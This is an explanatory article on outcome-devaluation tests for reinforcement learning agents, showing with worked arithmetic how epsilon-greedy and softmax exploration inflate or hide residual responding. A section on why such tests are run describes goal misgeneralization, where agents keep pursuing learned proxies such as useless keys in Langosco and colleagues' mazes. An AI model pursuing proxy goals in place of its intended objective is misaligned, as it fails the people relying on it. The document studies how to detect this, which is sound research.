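# Exploration noise and random action choice in devaluation tests of reinforcement learning agents

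## What a devaluation test measures and how learning agents choose actions

Outcome devaluation is a procedure for finding out why an animal, a person or a machine does what it has learned to do. An experimenter trains the subject to work for an outcome, makes that outcome less valuable, and then checks whether the subject works less for it. Psychologists devised the procedure for rats that press levers for food, and later adapted it for people. It can also be run on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. These agents often choose partly at random, which makes their results harder to interpret. An agent may keep taking an action that it no longer values, or take an action less often even though its valuation of that action has not changed.

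### The three stages of the test

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the typical experiment. During training, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where it finds a pellet. The experimenter then devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them before the test or by pairing them with illness so that it comes to dislike them. Finally, the experimenter gives the lever back and counts presses without delivering any pellets.

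*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the free feeding usually happens in the home cage, so the rat learns about the pellets without learning anything new about the lever. Withholding pellets at test keeps it that way. If pellets still arrived, the rat could press, taste a pellet it now dislikes, and learn from that to press less. A drop in pressing might then reflect only this new trial-and-error learning. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two facts it learned on separate occasions: the lever brings pellets, and pellets are no longer worth having. De Wit and colleagues state more generally that the subject must know which outcome the action brings, and must be able to judge that outcome by its present needs and use the judgement in deciding whether to act.

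A count of presses means little without a comparison, because animals tend to press less when pressing goes unrewarded, and a full animal may also be sluggish. The experiment in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for both effects. Before one test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking the flavour of a nutritional drink that they had earned by pressing. Before another, they drank a different flavour, which they had only had outside the training box. They drank similar amounts both times. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour. Fullness and the absence of reward cannot explain this difference, since both were the same in the two tests.

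### Goal-directed and habitual action

The best-known finding from rats is that moderately trained animals press a lever less when the pellets it delivers lose their value, while extensively trained animals may keep pressing for pellets they no longer want. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on knowing what the action brings and on the outcome's current value, and habitual when a cue triggers it regardless of that value.

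Overtraining does not always produce a habit, even in rats. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which animals could perform two different actions for two different foods. In these experiments, even extensively trained pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation. Entering the magazine, the step closest to the food, also seems to stay sensitive, though they call the evidence for this less persuasive. Anthony Dickinson, whose group first showed the overtraining effect, argued that it occurs because an overtrained animal no longer experiences any link between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. A rat that presses at a steady high rate and gets food at a steady rate never learns how much less it would get by pressing less. Consistent with this, even short training can produce habits if the reward rate depends only weakly on the rate of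 pressing.

The effect is hard to find in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits by overtraining and failed each time. In one attempt, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists, with either 2 or 33 training trials per signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants. Longer training did not make them keep pressing the pedal to protect that wrist. Thirty-three trials may not amount to overtraining, but two of the five attempts repeated the task from the only earlier human study to report the effect, with larger groups. That study had compared one day of training with three.

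These failures matter for interpreting a persistent response. If someone keeps working for a worthless outcome, the habit may be too strong, or the knowledge that should have overridden it may be too weak. Persistence shows that the outcome's current value did not affect the choice, but De Wit and colleagues concede that the tasks used so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Model-based and model-free learning

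*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, credits Daw and colleagues with linking goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning and habitual behaviour to model-free learning. A model-based learner stores which events follow which (press, then pellet in the magazine, then pellet eaten) and what each end point is worth. At the moment of choice, it searches forward through these events to work out the value of pressing. A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation, a running summary of how much reward has followed, and keeps no record of what the reward was.

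After the second stage of the test, the two kinds of learner value pressing the lever differently. Suppose a pellet was worth 1 and pressing has acquired a value of 1. The animal then eats pellets in its home cage and finds them worth 0. Both kinds of learner can learn this. At the lever, the model-based learner searches forward, reaches a pellet worth 0, and immediately values pressing at 0. The model-free learner looks up its stored value for pressing, which stays at 1 until the animal presses, gets a pellet and finds it bad. That can't happen during the test because no pellets are delivered. The model-free learner is less flexible but faster, since looking up a number takes far less computation than searching a tree of possible futures.

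Devaluation results correspond only loosely to learning mechanisms. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to newer accounts in which habits form through repetition alone, without stored values. Sutton and Barto cite Donahoe and Burgos, who argued that model-free processes can account for the results of devaluation experiments. A fall in responding is therefore good evidence that the outcome's new value affected the choice, but weaker evidence about how the agent made that choice.

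### Why test artificial agents

Researchers run the test on machines because an agent rewarded for one outcome also learns to pursue whatever leads to it, and they worry that it may come to pursue those means for their own sake. Such an agent will continue to pursue them after they stop leading to reward, and its behavior in training may not show this.

For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of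 the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes of the same kind and describes two goals an agent might have learned there. One rewards only chests, and the other also rewards keys. The two goals recommend roughly the same route in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but different routes in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. A surplus of keys is a mild devaluation, since only some of the keys lose their value. Making the chests worthless is a complete devaluation, because an agent that valued keys only for opening chests then has no reason to pick up any.

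Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to run a full devaluation test on an AI agent. An agent cannot be fed until it is full, so the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The experimenter then tests the agent without feedback, for the same reason as with rats. Learning can also be switched off in a program, but that would not be enough for a language-model agent, which reads the record of its actions and their results as it goes and can adjust to them without any change to its trained parameters. Even in a well-run test, Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to be weak evidence, because many different mechanisms can solve a task this simple. They would rely on interventions inside the network, such as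 silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to a response.

### From values to choices

Four terms from reinforcement learning are needed to say what such an agent does, and Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give them in their standard form. A state is the situation the agent is in. An action is anything it can do there. (Many psychologists keep the word "action" for goal-directed behaviour and say "response" for the rest; Sutton and Barto use it for both.) The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

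Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If an agent knew the true values, it could do no better than take the action with the highest one every time. In practice its values are estimates, and an agent that never tries anything else will not discover that an estimate is wrong. Hence the use of chance. Three rules for turning values into choices are common:

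- A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest value.
- An epsilon-greedy agent does the same, except that with a small probability, epsilon, it picks uniformly among all the actions.
- A softmax agent gives every action some probability, higher for higher values, and a number called the inverse temperature (beta) sets how strongly it favours the best.

Some agents learn a policy directly, and their choices need not follow any stored values. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated values. In a different game, where a coin always lay by the wall at the end of the level, the critic gave its highest values to positions touching that wall. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The choices of such an agent depend on the preference built into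 its policy, so relying on the critic's values could be misleading.

### A junction with a key and a coin

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an agent in a maze modelled on the key mazes stands at a junction with four actions. KEY picks up a key, which opens a chest worth 1. COIN picks up a coin worth 0.5. The other two actions are idle and bring nothing. If the chest is close enough that discounting can be ignored, the values after training are 1 for KEY, 0.5 for COIN and 0 for each idle action.

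The experimenter now makes the chest worthless. The coin is unchanged, so COIN stays at 0.5 and serves as the comparison, much as the second flavour did for the mice. The effect on KEY depends on the agent.

| Action | All agents, before | Fully adjusted agent, after | Partly adjusted agent, after | Unadjusted agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEY | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| COIN | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
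| Each idle action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fully adjusted agent behaves like a perfect model-based learner, and the unadjusted agent behaves like a purely model-free one. The partly adjusted agent could arise in more than one way. Daw and colleagues mention that the two systems' estimates could be averaged, and an agent that gave its stored value a weight of 30% and its recalculated value a weight of 70% would arrive at a value of 0.3. An agent might also arrive at 0.3 if training had left keys with some value of their own.

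Devaluation sensitivity is how much the agent's valuation of KEY falls after devaluation. It falls by 1 in the fully adjusted agent, by 0.7 in the partly adjusted one and not at all in the unadjusted one. Retained value is the value that remains. An experimenter watching the junction sees only how often the agent takes KEY, not either of these quantities. Residual responding is any choice of KEY after devaluation, whatever its cause.

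In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk to a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door made a key necessary, the agent always fetched the key. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Some of those pickups may have been random steps, because they sampled the model's output with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.7). Of the moves that left the shortest route, 75% went towards the key. This suggests that the agent tended to seek the key, although a random step on a grid will also quite often head towards it.

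The test records the agent's choices at the junction, but the question concerns its values. The action rule, the procedure that turns values or probabilities into a choice, can make the two differ in either direction. A fully adjusted agent that sometimes picks at random will still take KEY now and then, even though it assigns KEY no value. The partly adjusted agent, if it always takes its best action, will never take KEY, because it assigns COIN a higher value.

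## Epsilon-greedy exploration and the responses it leaves behind

An epsilon-greedy agent first decides at random whether to explore, which it does with probability epsilon (ε). Only then does it pick an action, either by a uniform draw or by taking the one with the highest value. (When two actions tie for the highest value, the program needs a further rule, such as taking the first on its list.)

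The random draw includes the action the agent already prefers, so that action can come up whether or not the agent explores. Any other action can come up only if the agent explores, which has probability ε, and the draw then lands on that action, which has probability 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Multiplying the two gives the second line of the rule as *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it:

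- probability of the preferred action: 1 − ε + ε/|A|
- probability of each other action: ε/|A|

At the junction, with four actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 0.925 and each other action with probability 0.025. Before devaluation KEY has the highest value, so the agent takes it 92.5% of the time. After devaluation a fully adjusted agent prefers COIN, and its KEY choices fall to 2.5%, the same rate as each idle action. This minimum, an average of one KEY choice in every 40 decisions, is the exploration floor.

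The floor depends on details of the program. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a version in which an exploring agent picks at random from every action except the preferred one, which makes the floor ε/(|A| − 1), or 0.033 at the junction. Having more actions lowers the floor. With 18 actions and an epsilon of 0.1, it is below 0.006. Actions with the same effect raise it because their probabilities add up. If one of the idle actions also picked up the key, a fully adjusted agent would pick up the key 5% of the time.

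### Single decisions, whole episodes and detours

A 2.5% chance of choosing KEY at each decision produces a much higher rate when experimenters count episodes instead of decisions, as they often do. Suppose the agent reaches the junction 20 times in an episode, with a fresh key each time, and its choices are independent. The chance that it never takes KEY is 0.975 to the power 20, or about 0.60, so about 40% of episodes contain at least one KEY choice, and all of these choices are accidental. With 100 visits, the figure is 92%.

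| Agent | Fall in the value of KEY | KEY choices per decision, after | Episodes of 20 decisions with a KEY choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully adjusted | 1 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Partly adjusted | 0.7 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Unadjusted | 0 | 92.5% | almost 100% |

Reporting only that the agent "still collected keys in 40% of episodes" would make a fully adjusted agent look strongly attached to them. GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, but this is also a per-run figure and is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances each run offered.

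Exploration rarely reaches an outcome that takes several specific non-greedy steps. Suppose the key lies three steps off the agent's route, and at each of those steps the greedy choice is to turn back. An agent that has fully adjusted to the devaluation must then explore three times in a row and draw the right action each time. The probability of this is 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. With 20 opportunities per episode, the agent would reach the key in about one episode in 3,200. *Agent Spaces* (2021) gives the general result that an epsilon-greedy agent has some chance of following any path, but the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that depart from the greedy choice.

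Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) built a test environment on similar arithmetic in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Each state in their "Blind Cliffwalk" offers two actions, one of which ends the episode, and the only reward comes after n correct choices in a row. An agent choosing at random reaches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In their longest version, with 16 states, that is 1 in 65,536, about the same as the probability of taking three steps against the greedy policy at an epsilon of 0.1.

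Epsilon therefore does not explain why an agent regularly completes a long detour for a worthless key. This holds only if every step of the detour goes against the greedy choice. If the route to the coin runs right past the key, the agent can pick up the key with a single random step.

### Recovering the greedy choice rate

For single decisions, an experimenter can subtract the floor. Let p be the observed rate of KEY choices, and g the share of decisions in which KEY is the greedy choice. The agent takes KEY either because it is not exploring and KEY is greedy, or because it is exploring and the draw lands on KEY:

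p = (1 − ε)g + ε/|A|

Solving for g gives the correction:

g = (p − ε/|A|) / (1 − ε)

An observed rate of 0.025 gives a g of 0, and 0.925 gives a g of 1. For one agent with fixed values at one junction, the true g can only be 0 or 1. Values in between come from pooling data from several agents or junctions. If 20 separately trained agents together take KEY 16% of the time, g is (0.16 − 0.025)/0.9 = 0.15, which means that three of the 20 still prefer KEY.

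The estimate is noisy in small samples. In 200 decisions, a fully adjusted agent will choose KEY five times on average, but any count from one to nine is unsurprising. A single KEY choice gives a g of −0.02. Such negative values are only sampling error, and an experimenter who rounds them up to zero before averaging will overstate how often agents still prefer KEY.

The correction also rests on three assumptions. One is that the experimenter knows which epsilon was in force. The experimenter can get this wrong because epsilon usually changes during training. Poole and Mackworth recommend acting more randomly early on and more greedily later in *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) lowered epsilon linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over 250,000 steps in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An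 agent saved halfway through such a schedule has an epsilon of about 0.5. If it kept that setting at test, a fully adjusted agent at the junction would take KEY 12.6% of the time, and an experimenter who assumed the final value of 0.01 would wrongly conclude that KEY was still the greedy choice in one decision out of eight.

The formula also assumes a uniform draw over all the actions. For the version that draws only among the other actions, its error is small at the junction, where it gives 0.01 when the true g is 0. With only two actions, the error grows to almost 0.06.

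The assumption of a single decision matters most in practice. In a maze, an exploratory move changes the agent's position and so its next greedy choice. Suppose an unadjusted agent must make five correct moves in a row to reach a key, and any wrong move sends it through a one-way door. It gets the key in 0.925⁵, or 68%, of episodes. Putting 0.68 into the formula gives a g of about 0.72, although KEY was the greedy aim every time. The error can also go the other way. A random step may push a fully adjusted agent into a side corridor where the shortest way back to the coin crosses the key's square. The agent then picks up the key by a greedy move, although it assigns the key no value.

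A program can log which actions were chosen at random, so the experimenter can exclude key pickups made by those actions. This doesn't exclude pickups that happen because an earlier random action moved the agent off its path. To account for those, the experimenter needs a comparison, such as a reference agent whose value for keys is set to zero by hand, run through the same mazes with the same epsilon.

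### Falls in value that do not show

The partly adjusted agent in the table has the same choice rates as the fully adjusted one, although it still values KEY at 0.3. This is because epsilon-greedy choice depends only on which action has the highest value. Once that action is COIN, KEY gets 2.5% of choices whether its value is 0.49, 0.3 or 0. As long as KEY has the highest value, it gets 92.5%, so a fall in its value from 1 to 0.6 does not change how often the agent chooses it.

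Epsilon-greedy ignores estimated values when it explores. Poole and Mackworth count this as a weakness for learning, since an agent would do better to explore actions that look promising. O'Reilly's *The Softmax Algorithm* gives an example with two slot machines, where the worse one pays out 10% of the time and the better one pays out either 13% or 99% of the time. In both cases, the agent explores the worse machine at a rate of ε/2.

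The result of a devaluation test therefore depends on the alternative as much as on the devalued action. If the coin is replaced with one worth 0.1, the partly adjusted agent goes back to taking KEY 92.5% of the time, even though it values keys the same as before. Correcting for g doesn't solve this, because the correction recovers how often KEY ranks first, not how far its value is above or below the alternative's. Offering coins of several values would narrow down the key's value, provided the agent knows what each coin is worth. An agent that takes the key over a coin worth 0.2 but not over one worth 0.4 values the key somewhere in between.

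### How exploration changes the values themselves

Epsilon can also affect what an agent learns, depending on the learning algorithm. Two common ones, Q-learning and SARSA, differ in a single term. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both algorithms move the stored value of that action towards r plus the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′
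- SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

SARSA is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. An exploring agent sometimes takes a bad next action, and SARSA includes that action's low value in the average. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, SARSA therefore converges to the values of the epsilon-greedy policy, including the effects of its exploratory actions. Q-learning converges to the values the agent would have if it stopped exploring, even while it is still exploring.

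The standard illustration is the cliff-walking problem from Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019), each step carries a penalty of 1 and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge. With four moves and an epsilon of 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent following that route has a 0.025 probability of stepping off at each step along the edge, the same as the rate of accidental KEY choices at the junction. This adds an expected penalty of 2.5 to the usual 1 for each of those steps. A route one row further from the cliff is only two steps longer.

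SARSA takes the risk of exploratory falls into account and learns the safer route. Q-learning ignores this risk, learns the route along the edge, and keeps falling off during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same difference in simulations with an epsilon of 0.3. Both algorithms can reach the shortest route if epsilon shrinks towards zero as they learn.

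A modest change in epsilon can be enough to reverse a preference. Poole and Mackworth's *On-Policy Learning* gives the learned values for a small problem in which going up from the starting state leads towards a place where random moves are dangerous:

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 |

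A similar effect could spoil a devaluation test before it begins. In a hypothetical test, the path from the key to the chest runs beside a pit for 30 steps. One of the four moves at each step leads into the pit, which ends the episode. The coin is at the junction, away from the pit. An agent with an epsilon of 0.1 reaches the chest with probability 0.975³⁰, or 0.47. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning still values KEY at 1, but SARSA values it at 0.47, below COIN. The SARSA agent therefore takes KEY only 2.5% of the time, both before and after devaluation. An experimenter who looked only at the rate after devaluation would conclude that the agent had fully adjusted, but its choices could not have shown any adjustment because it already avoided KEY.

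Switching exploration off for the test doesn't fix this, because the stored values still include the losses from accidents during training. Poole and Mackworth suggest Q-learning for an agent that will not explore once it is in use, and SARSA for one that will. With either method, the choice rates before and after devaluation must come from the same agent at the same epsilon.

### Exploration noise at test time

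Whether researchers switch epsilon off at test varies by field. Those who train agents on Atari video games have long left a little exploration in, partly so that an agent cannot succeed by replaying one memorised sequence of moves. Some agents also score better with it. The amount of exploration left in has changed. Schaul and colleagues list an epsilon of 0.05 for DQN, the 2015 system that first reached human-level scores on many of these games. For a tuned version of its successor, Double DQN, they list 0.001 in the final evaluation and 0.01 in the periodic checks during training.

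Both conventions remained in use for some years. Gogianu and colleagues used a test epsilon of 0.05 for an agent that copied the original DQN settings and 0.001 for agents that they compared with Rainbow, a later and stronger system. In 2024, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues described testing at 0.001 as standard protocol in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*.

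At the lower setting, accidental actions are rare per decision but can still occur in a long game. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 108,000 frames per episode, or 27,000 decisions at one every four frames. In a game with 18 actions, an agent that never prefers a particular action will still take it about 75 times in a full-length episode at an epsilon of 0.05. At 0.001, it will take the action 1.5 times on average, and 78% of such episodes will include it at least once. A devaluation test that measured whether the agent *ever* performed the devalued action would be nearly useless at either setting.

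Epsilon-greedy choice needs a list of actions, but a robot joint or a steering wheel has a continuous range. Agents for such tasks often explore by adding Gaussian noise, a random number from a bell curve, to their preferred action. How often the noise produces a devalued action depends on how far that action is from the preferred one. Suppose an agent steers straight for the coin, and any heading more than 20 degrees to the left takes it to the key. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a single draw sends the agent towards the key 2.3% of the time, close to the floor at the junction. If the threshold is 50 degrees, the chance is below one in a million. No single correction like ε/|A| covers both cases, but the experimenter can leave the noise out at test, since the program adds it only after the agent has chosen an action.

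## Softmax temperature and partial responding

A softmax agent draws every choice at random, with probabilities that depend on the values of all the actions, and has no separate exploration step. Its choices therefore show drops in value that an epsilon-greedy agent's choices hide. When KEY's value drops from 1 to 0.6, the epsilon-greedy agent at the junction still takes KEY 92.5% of the time, while a softmax agent with an inverse temperature of 5 reduces its KEY choices from 91% to 59%. The drawback is that a residual KEY rate has more possible causes, because it depends on the inverse temperature and the values of the other actions as well as KEY's remaining value.

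### The rule and its log-odds

The softmax rule gives action a in state s the probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over every available action b, including a itself. The exponential turns each value into a positive number, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* writes the same rule with a temperature τ, which divides the values instead of multiplying them, so τ is 1/β. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that three lines of work arrived at this formula independently: Luce's theory of choice, McFadden's economics and Boltzmann's statistical mechanics.

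Dividing the probability of KEY by that of COIN cancels the sum, which is the same for both:

π(KEY) / π(COIN) = exp(βQ(KEY)) / exp(βQ(COIN))

Taking the logarithm of each side gives the log-odds:

ln[π(KEY) / π(COIN)] = β × [Q(KEY) − Q(COIN)]

If devaluation lowers KEY's value but does not change COIN's, the log-odds of choosing KEY over COIN fall by β times the drop in KEY's value. With a β of 5, they fall by 5 in a fully adjusted agent, from 2.5 to −2.5, and by 3.5 in the partly adjusted agent, whose KEY value drops by 0.7. An idle action would work equally well as the comparison, since its value does not change either.

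The same fall in log-odds can mean quite different changes in probability. The log-odds of choosing KEY fall by 1 when an agent with a β of 1 loses all of KEY's value, and also when an agent with a β of 5 loses only a fifth of it. The KEY rate drops from 0.427 to 0.215 in the first agent and from 0.913 to 0.794 in the second.

### How much responding survives

With a β of 5, the exponentials before devaluation are 148.4 for KEY, 12.2 for COIN and 1 for each idle action. KEY's probability is 148.4/162.6, or 0.913. Full adjustment lowers KEY's exponential to 1 and its probability to 1/15.2, or 0.066. With a β of 1, the exponentials start at 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1. KEY's probability falls only from 0.427 to 0.215, so an agent that assigns KEY no value still chooses it about half as often as before.

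| Inverse temperature (β) | KEY rate before devaluation | Partly adjusted agent, after | Fully adjusted agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.240 | 0.066 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.018 | under 0.001 |

The partly adjusted agent's KEY rate hardly changes between a β of 0 and a β of 5. Helzner proves that less random choice can make an action more likely even if it is not the best one. Raising β makes an action more likely as long as its value exceeds the average value of the agent's choices, and less likely once the average exceeds it. At a β of 0 the average is 0.2, below KEY's 0.3, so KEY's rate rises at first. It peaks at a β of about 2.2, then declines as the agent increasingly chooses COIN. A KEY rate of around a quarter is therefore very weak evidence of this agent's β.

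It is also weak evidence of whether the agent has adjusted. A partly adjusted agent with a β of 5 takes KEY 24.0% of the time, and a fully adjusted agent with a β of 1 takes it 21.5% of the time. An experimenter would need about 4,400 decisions from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Schulz and Scheuber insist on comparing repeated runs, because two identical copies of an agent may act differently on the same input. Repeated runs are necessary here, but they only make the estimate of the 21.5% more precise and do not remove the responses that randomness produces.

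The rest of the data makes these two agents easier to tell apart. The noisy agent takes KEY exactly as often as each idle action, while the partly adjusted agent takes KEY more than four times as often as each idle action. Their KEY rates before devaluation also differ, at 0.427 and 0.913, which helps distinguish them if β did not change between the phases. Because their residual rates nearly match, reporting only the residual rate could hide these differences.

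### Temperature and the scale of value

Choice data, however plentiful, also cannot separate β from the scale of the values, because choice probabilities depend only on the products βQ. An agent with a β of 5 and values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 makes every choice with the same probability as an agent with a β of 1 and values of 5, 2.5, 0 and 0. Devaluation lowers the value by 1 unit in the first agent and 5 units in the second, but the log-odds fall by 5 in both.

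The same problem arises wherever researchers infer values from choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes it for choices between pairs of options, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes it for players in competitive games. According to the second paper, assuming the wrong temperature biases the scale of the recovered rewards. At the junction, the partly adjusted agent with a β of 5 prefers KEY to an idle action by 1.5 in log-odds. An experimenter who assumed a β of 1 would conclude that KEY had a retained value of 1.5, which is more than the chest ever gave as a reward.

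Adding a constant to all the values doesn't change the softmax choice probabilities either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with the temperature fixed, this is the only change in values that leaves those probabilities the same. If the temperature is also unknown, choices determine values only up to a shift and a change of scale, but they still determine the ratios of differences between values. In the partly adjusted agent, KEY's lead over an idle action falls from 5 to 1.5, which is 30% of the original lead. Choices would reveal this percentage whatever the value of β, as long as β stayed constant.

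To get further, an analyst has to assume a scale for the values. *The Missing Coefficients* makes the reward weights add up to 1, and Helzner sets the worst possible outcome to 0 and the best to 1. At the junction, the analyst could use the unchanged actions to set the scale. If the analyst assumes that the agent values COIN at 0.5 and an idle action at 0, log-odds of 2.5 between them imply a β of 5, which can then be used to calculate KEY's value. But the agent may value COIN differently, in which case the estimates of β and KEY's value will both be wrong. Helzner recommends comparing estimates of β only within a single experimental design.

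Fixing the scale doesn't explain why KEY has the value it does. In Helzner's model, an action's value combines how likely the agent thinks each outcome is with how much it wants that outcome. An agent with a KEY value of 0.3 might still want the contents of a chest it knows to be worthless, or it might think there is a 30% chance that the chest still gives a reward of 1. In his simulations, realistic numbers of choices were enough to estimate β precisely but hardly separated beliefs from wants.

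### Reward units and effective temperature

Because β multiplies the values, rescaling the rewards has the same effect as rescaling β. If an experimenter divides every reward by five, so that the chest pays 0.2 and the coin 0.1, an agent with a β of 5 will choose as if β were 1. The share of KEY responding that remains after full adjustment rises from 7% to 50%. Two laboratories could run the same maze in different reward units and report very different levels of residual KEY responding for agents that had adjusted equally well.

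This matters in practice for agents that learn to act randomly because their training objective rewards it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, reports that the reward scale acts as an inverse temperature. In its tests on a simulated walking robot, small rewards left the policy nearly uniform and badly hurt performance. The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and its best value differed from task to task. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) uses the same equivalence in the other direction, treating a gradual change in temperature as a gradual change in reward size.

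A language model's sampling temperature divides its scores for possible next words, whereas the softmax temperature discussed here applies to the values of actions. The two temperatures need not change together. Helzner varied the sampling temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and betting on urns with uncertain contents, and estimated how closely each model's choices followed expected utility. Sampling temperature clearly affected the estimates in two of the four combinations of model and task, and he considers the other two inconclusive. Lowering the sampling temperature in a devaluation test would make the model's wording less random, but an experimenter could not assume that it had raised β by a corresponding amount.

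### What the other actions are worth

The sum in the softmax formula includes every action, so the residual KEY rate depends on the alternatives even when KEY's own value is 0. For a fully adjusted agent with a β of 5:

| Value of COIN | KEY rate after devaluation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 21.5% |
| 0 | 25.0% |

The agent values keys the same in all four rows. When the coin is worth 0.1, it chooses KEY at the same rate as the noisier agent does when the coin is worth 0.5, because β times the coin's value is 0.5 in both cases.

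When the coin is worthless too, the agent takes KEY a quarter of the time at any β, because all four values are equal and β has no differences to multiply. This is consistent with full adjustment, since the agent gains nothing by avoiding KEY and, under expected utility theory, it may choose any of the tied options. A maze in which the chest is the only reward is a weak devaluation test for the same reason. Once the chest is worthless, even a perfectly adjusted agent wanders at random and picks up any keys it reaches.

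Making the outcome harmful gives a clearer result. If opening the chest gave the agent a reward of −1, and taking KEY committed it to opening the chest, KEY's value would be −1. A fully adjusted agent would then take KEY 9.2% of the time with a β of 1, and less than 0.1% of the time with a β of 5. But if the agent could pick up the key and walk past the chest, KEY's value would be 0 again, and the residual would return to 21.5% with a β of 1 and 6.6% with a β of 5.

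### One lever or two in simulated rats

Daw and colleagues used softmax choice to simulate the rat experiments. Their simulated rat has both a model-based and a model-free controller, and each keeps a probability distribution over the value of every action. For each action, the controller with the smaller variance supplies the value, and the softmax rule turns the winning values into a choice. (The main text describes the probability of an action as proportional to its value, which would mean no choices at all for a worthless action. The Methods section gives the exponential rule.)

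They divided the probability of an action after devaluation by its probability in the same state without devaluation. Under the softmax rule, any drop in an action's value lowered its probability. They averaged 250 runs of a task with one lever and one food, and 1,000 runs of a task in which a lever and a chain delivered different foods. The results matched the pattern in rats. The model-free controller took over only lever pressing in the one-lever task, after long training, and the model-based controller kept control of everything else.

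The fractions from the two tasks are not directly comparable, because the alternatives differ. In the one-lever task, the simulated rat starts with a choice between pressing the lever and going straight to the magazine, which is still empty. If the food becomes worth exactly nothing, neither action is better than the other, and a fully adjusted rat presses half the time. Its pressing rate before devaluation cannot have been above 1, so the fraction that survives can't be below 0.5. In the task with two foods, the chain still delivers something valuable, and pressing can fall almost to zero. For a fully adjusted rat that values the wanted food at 1 and everything else at 0, the softmax formula gives the following fractions:

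| β | One lever, one food | Lever and chain, two foods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The learned values in the simulations could level off well below the true payoffs, because the simulated rats allowed for the task changing. This has the same effect as a lower β and makes the surviving fractions larger. A rat with a second food available will therefore look more sensitive to devaluation than a rat with one, even if both have adjusted fully. Daw and colleagues could check the explanation for each result, since their program recorded which controller was in charge in most of the runs. An experimenter with a real rat, or with an agent whose workings are hard to read, can observe only the response rates.

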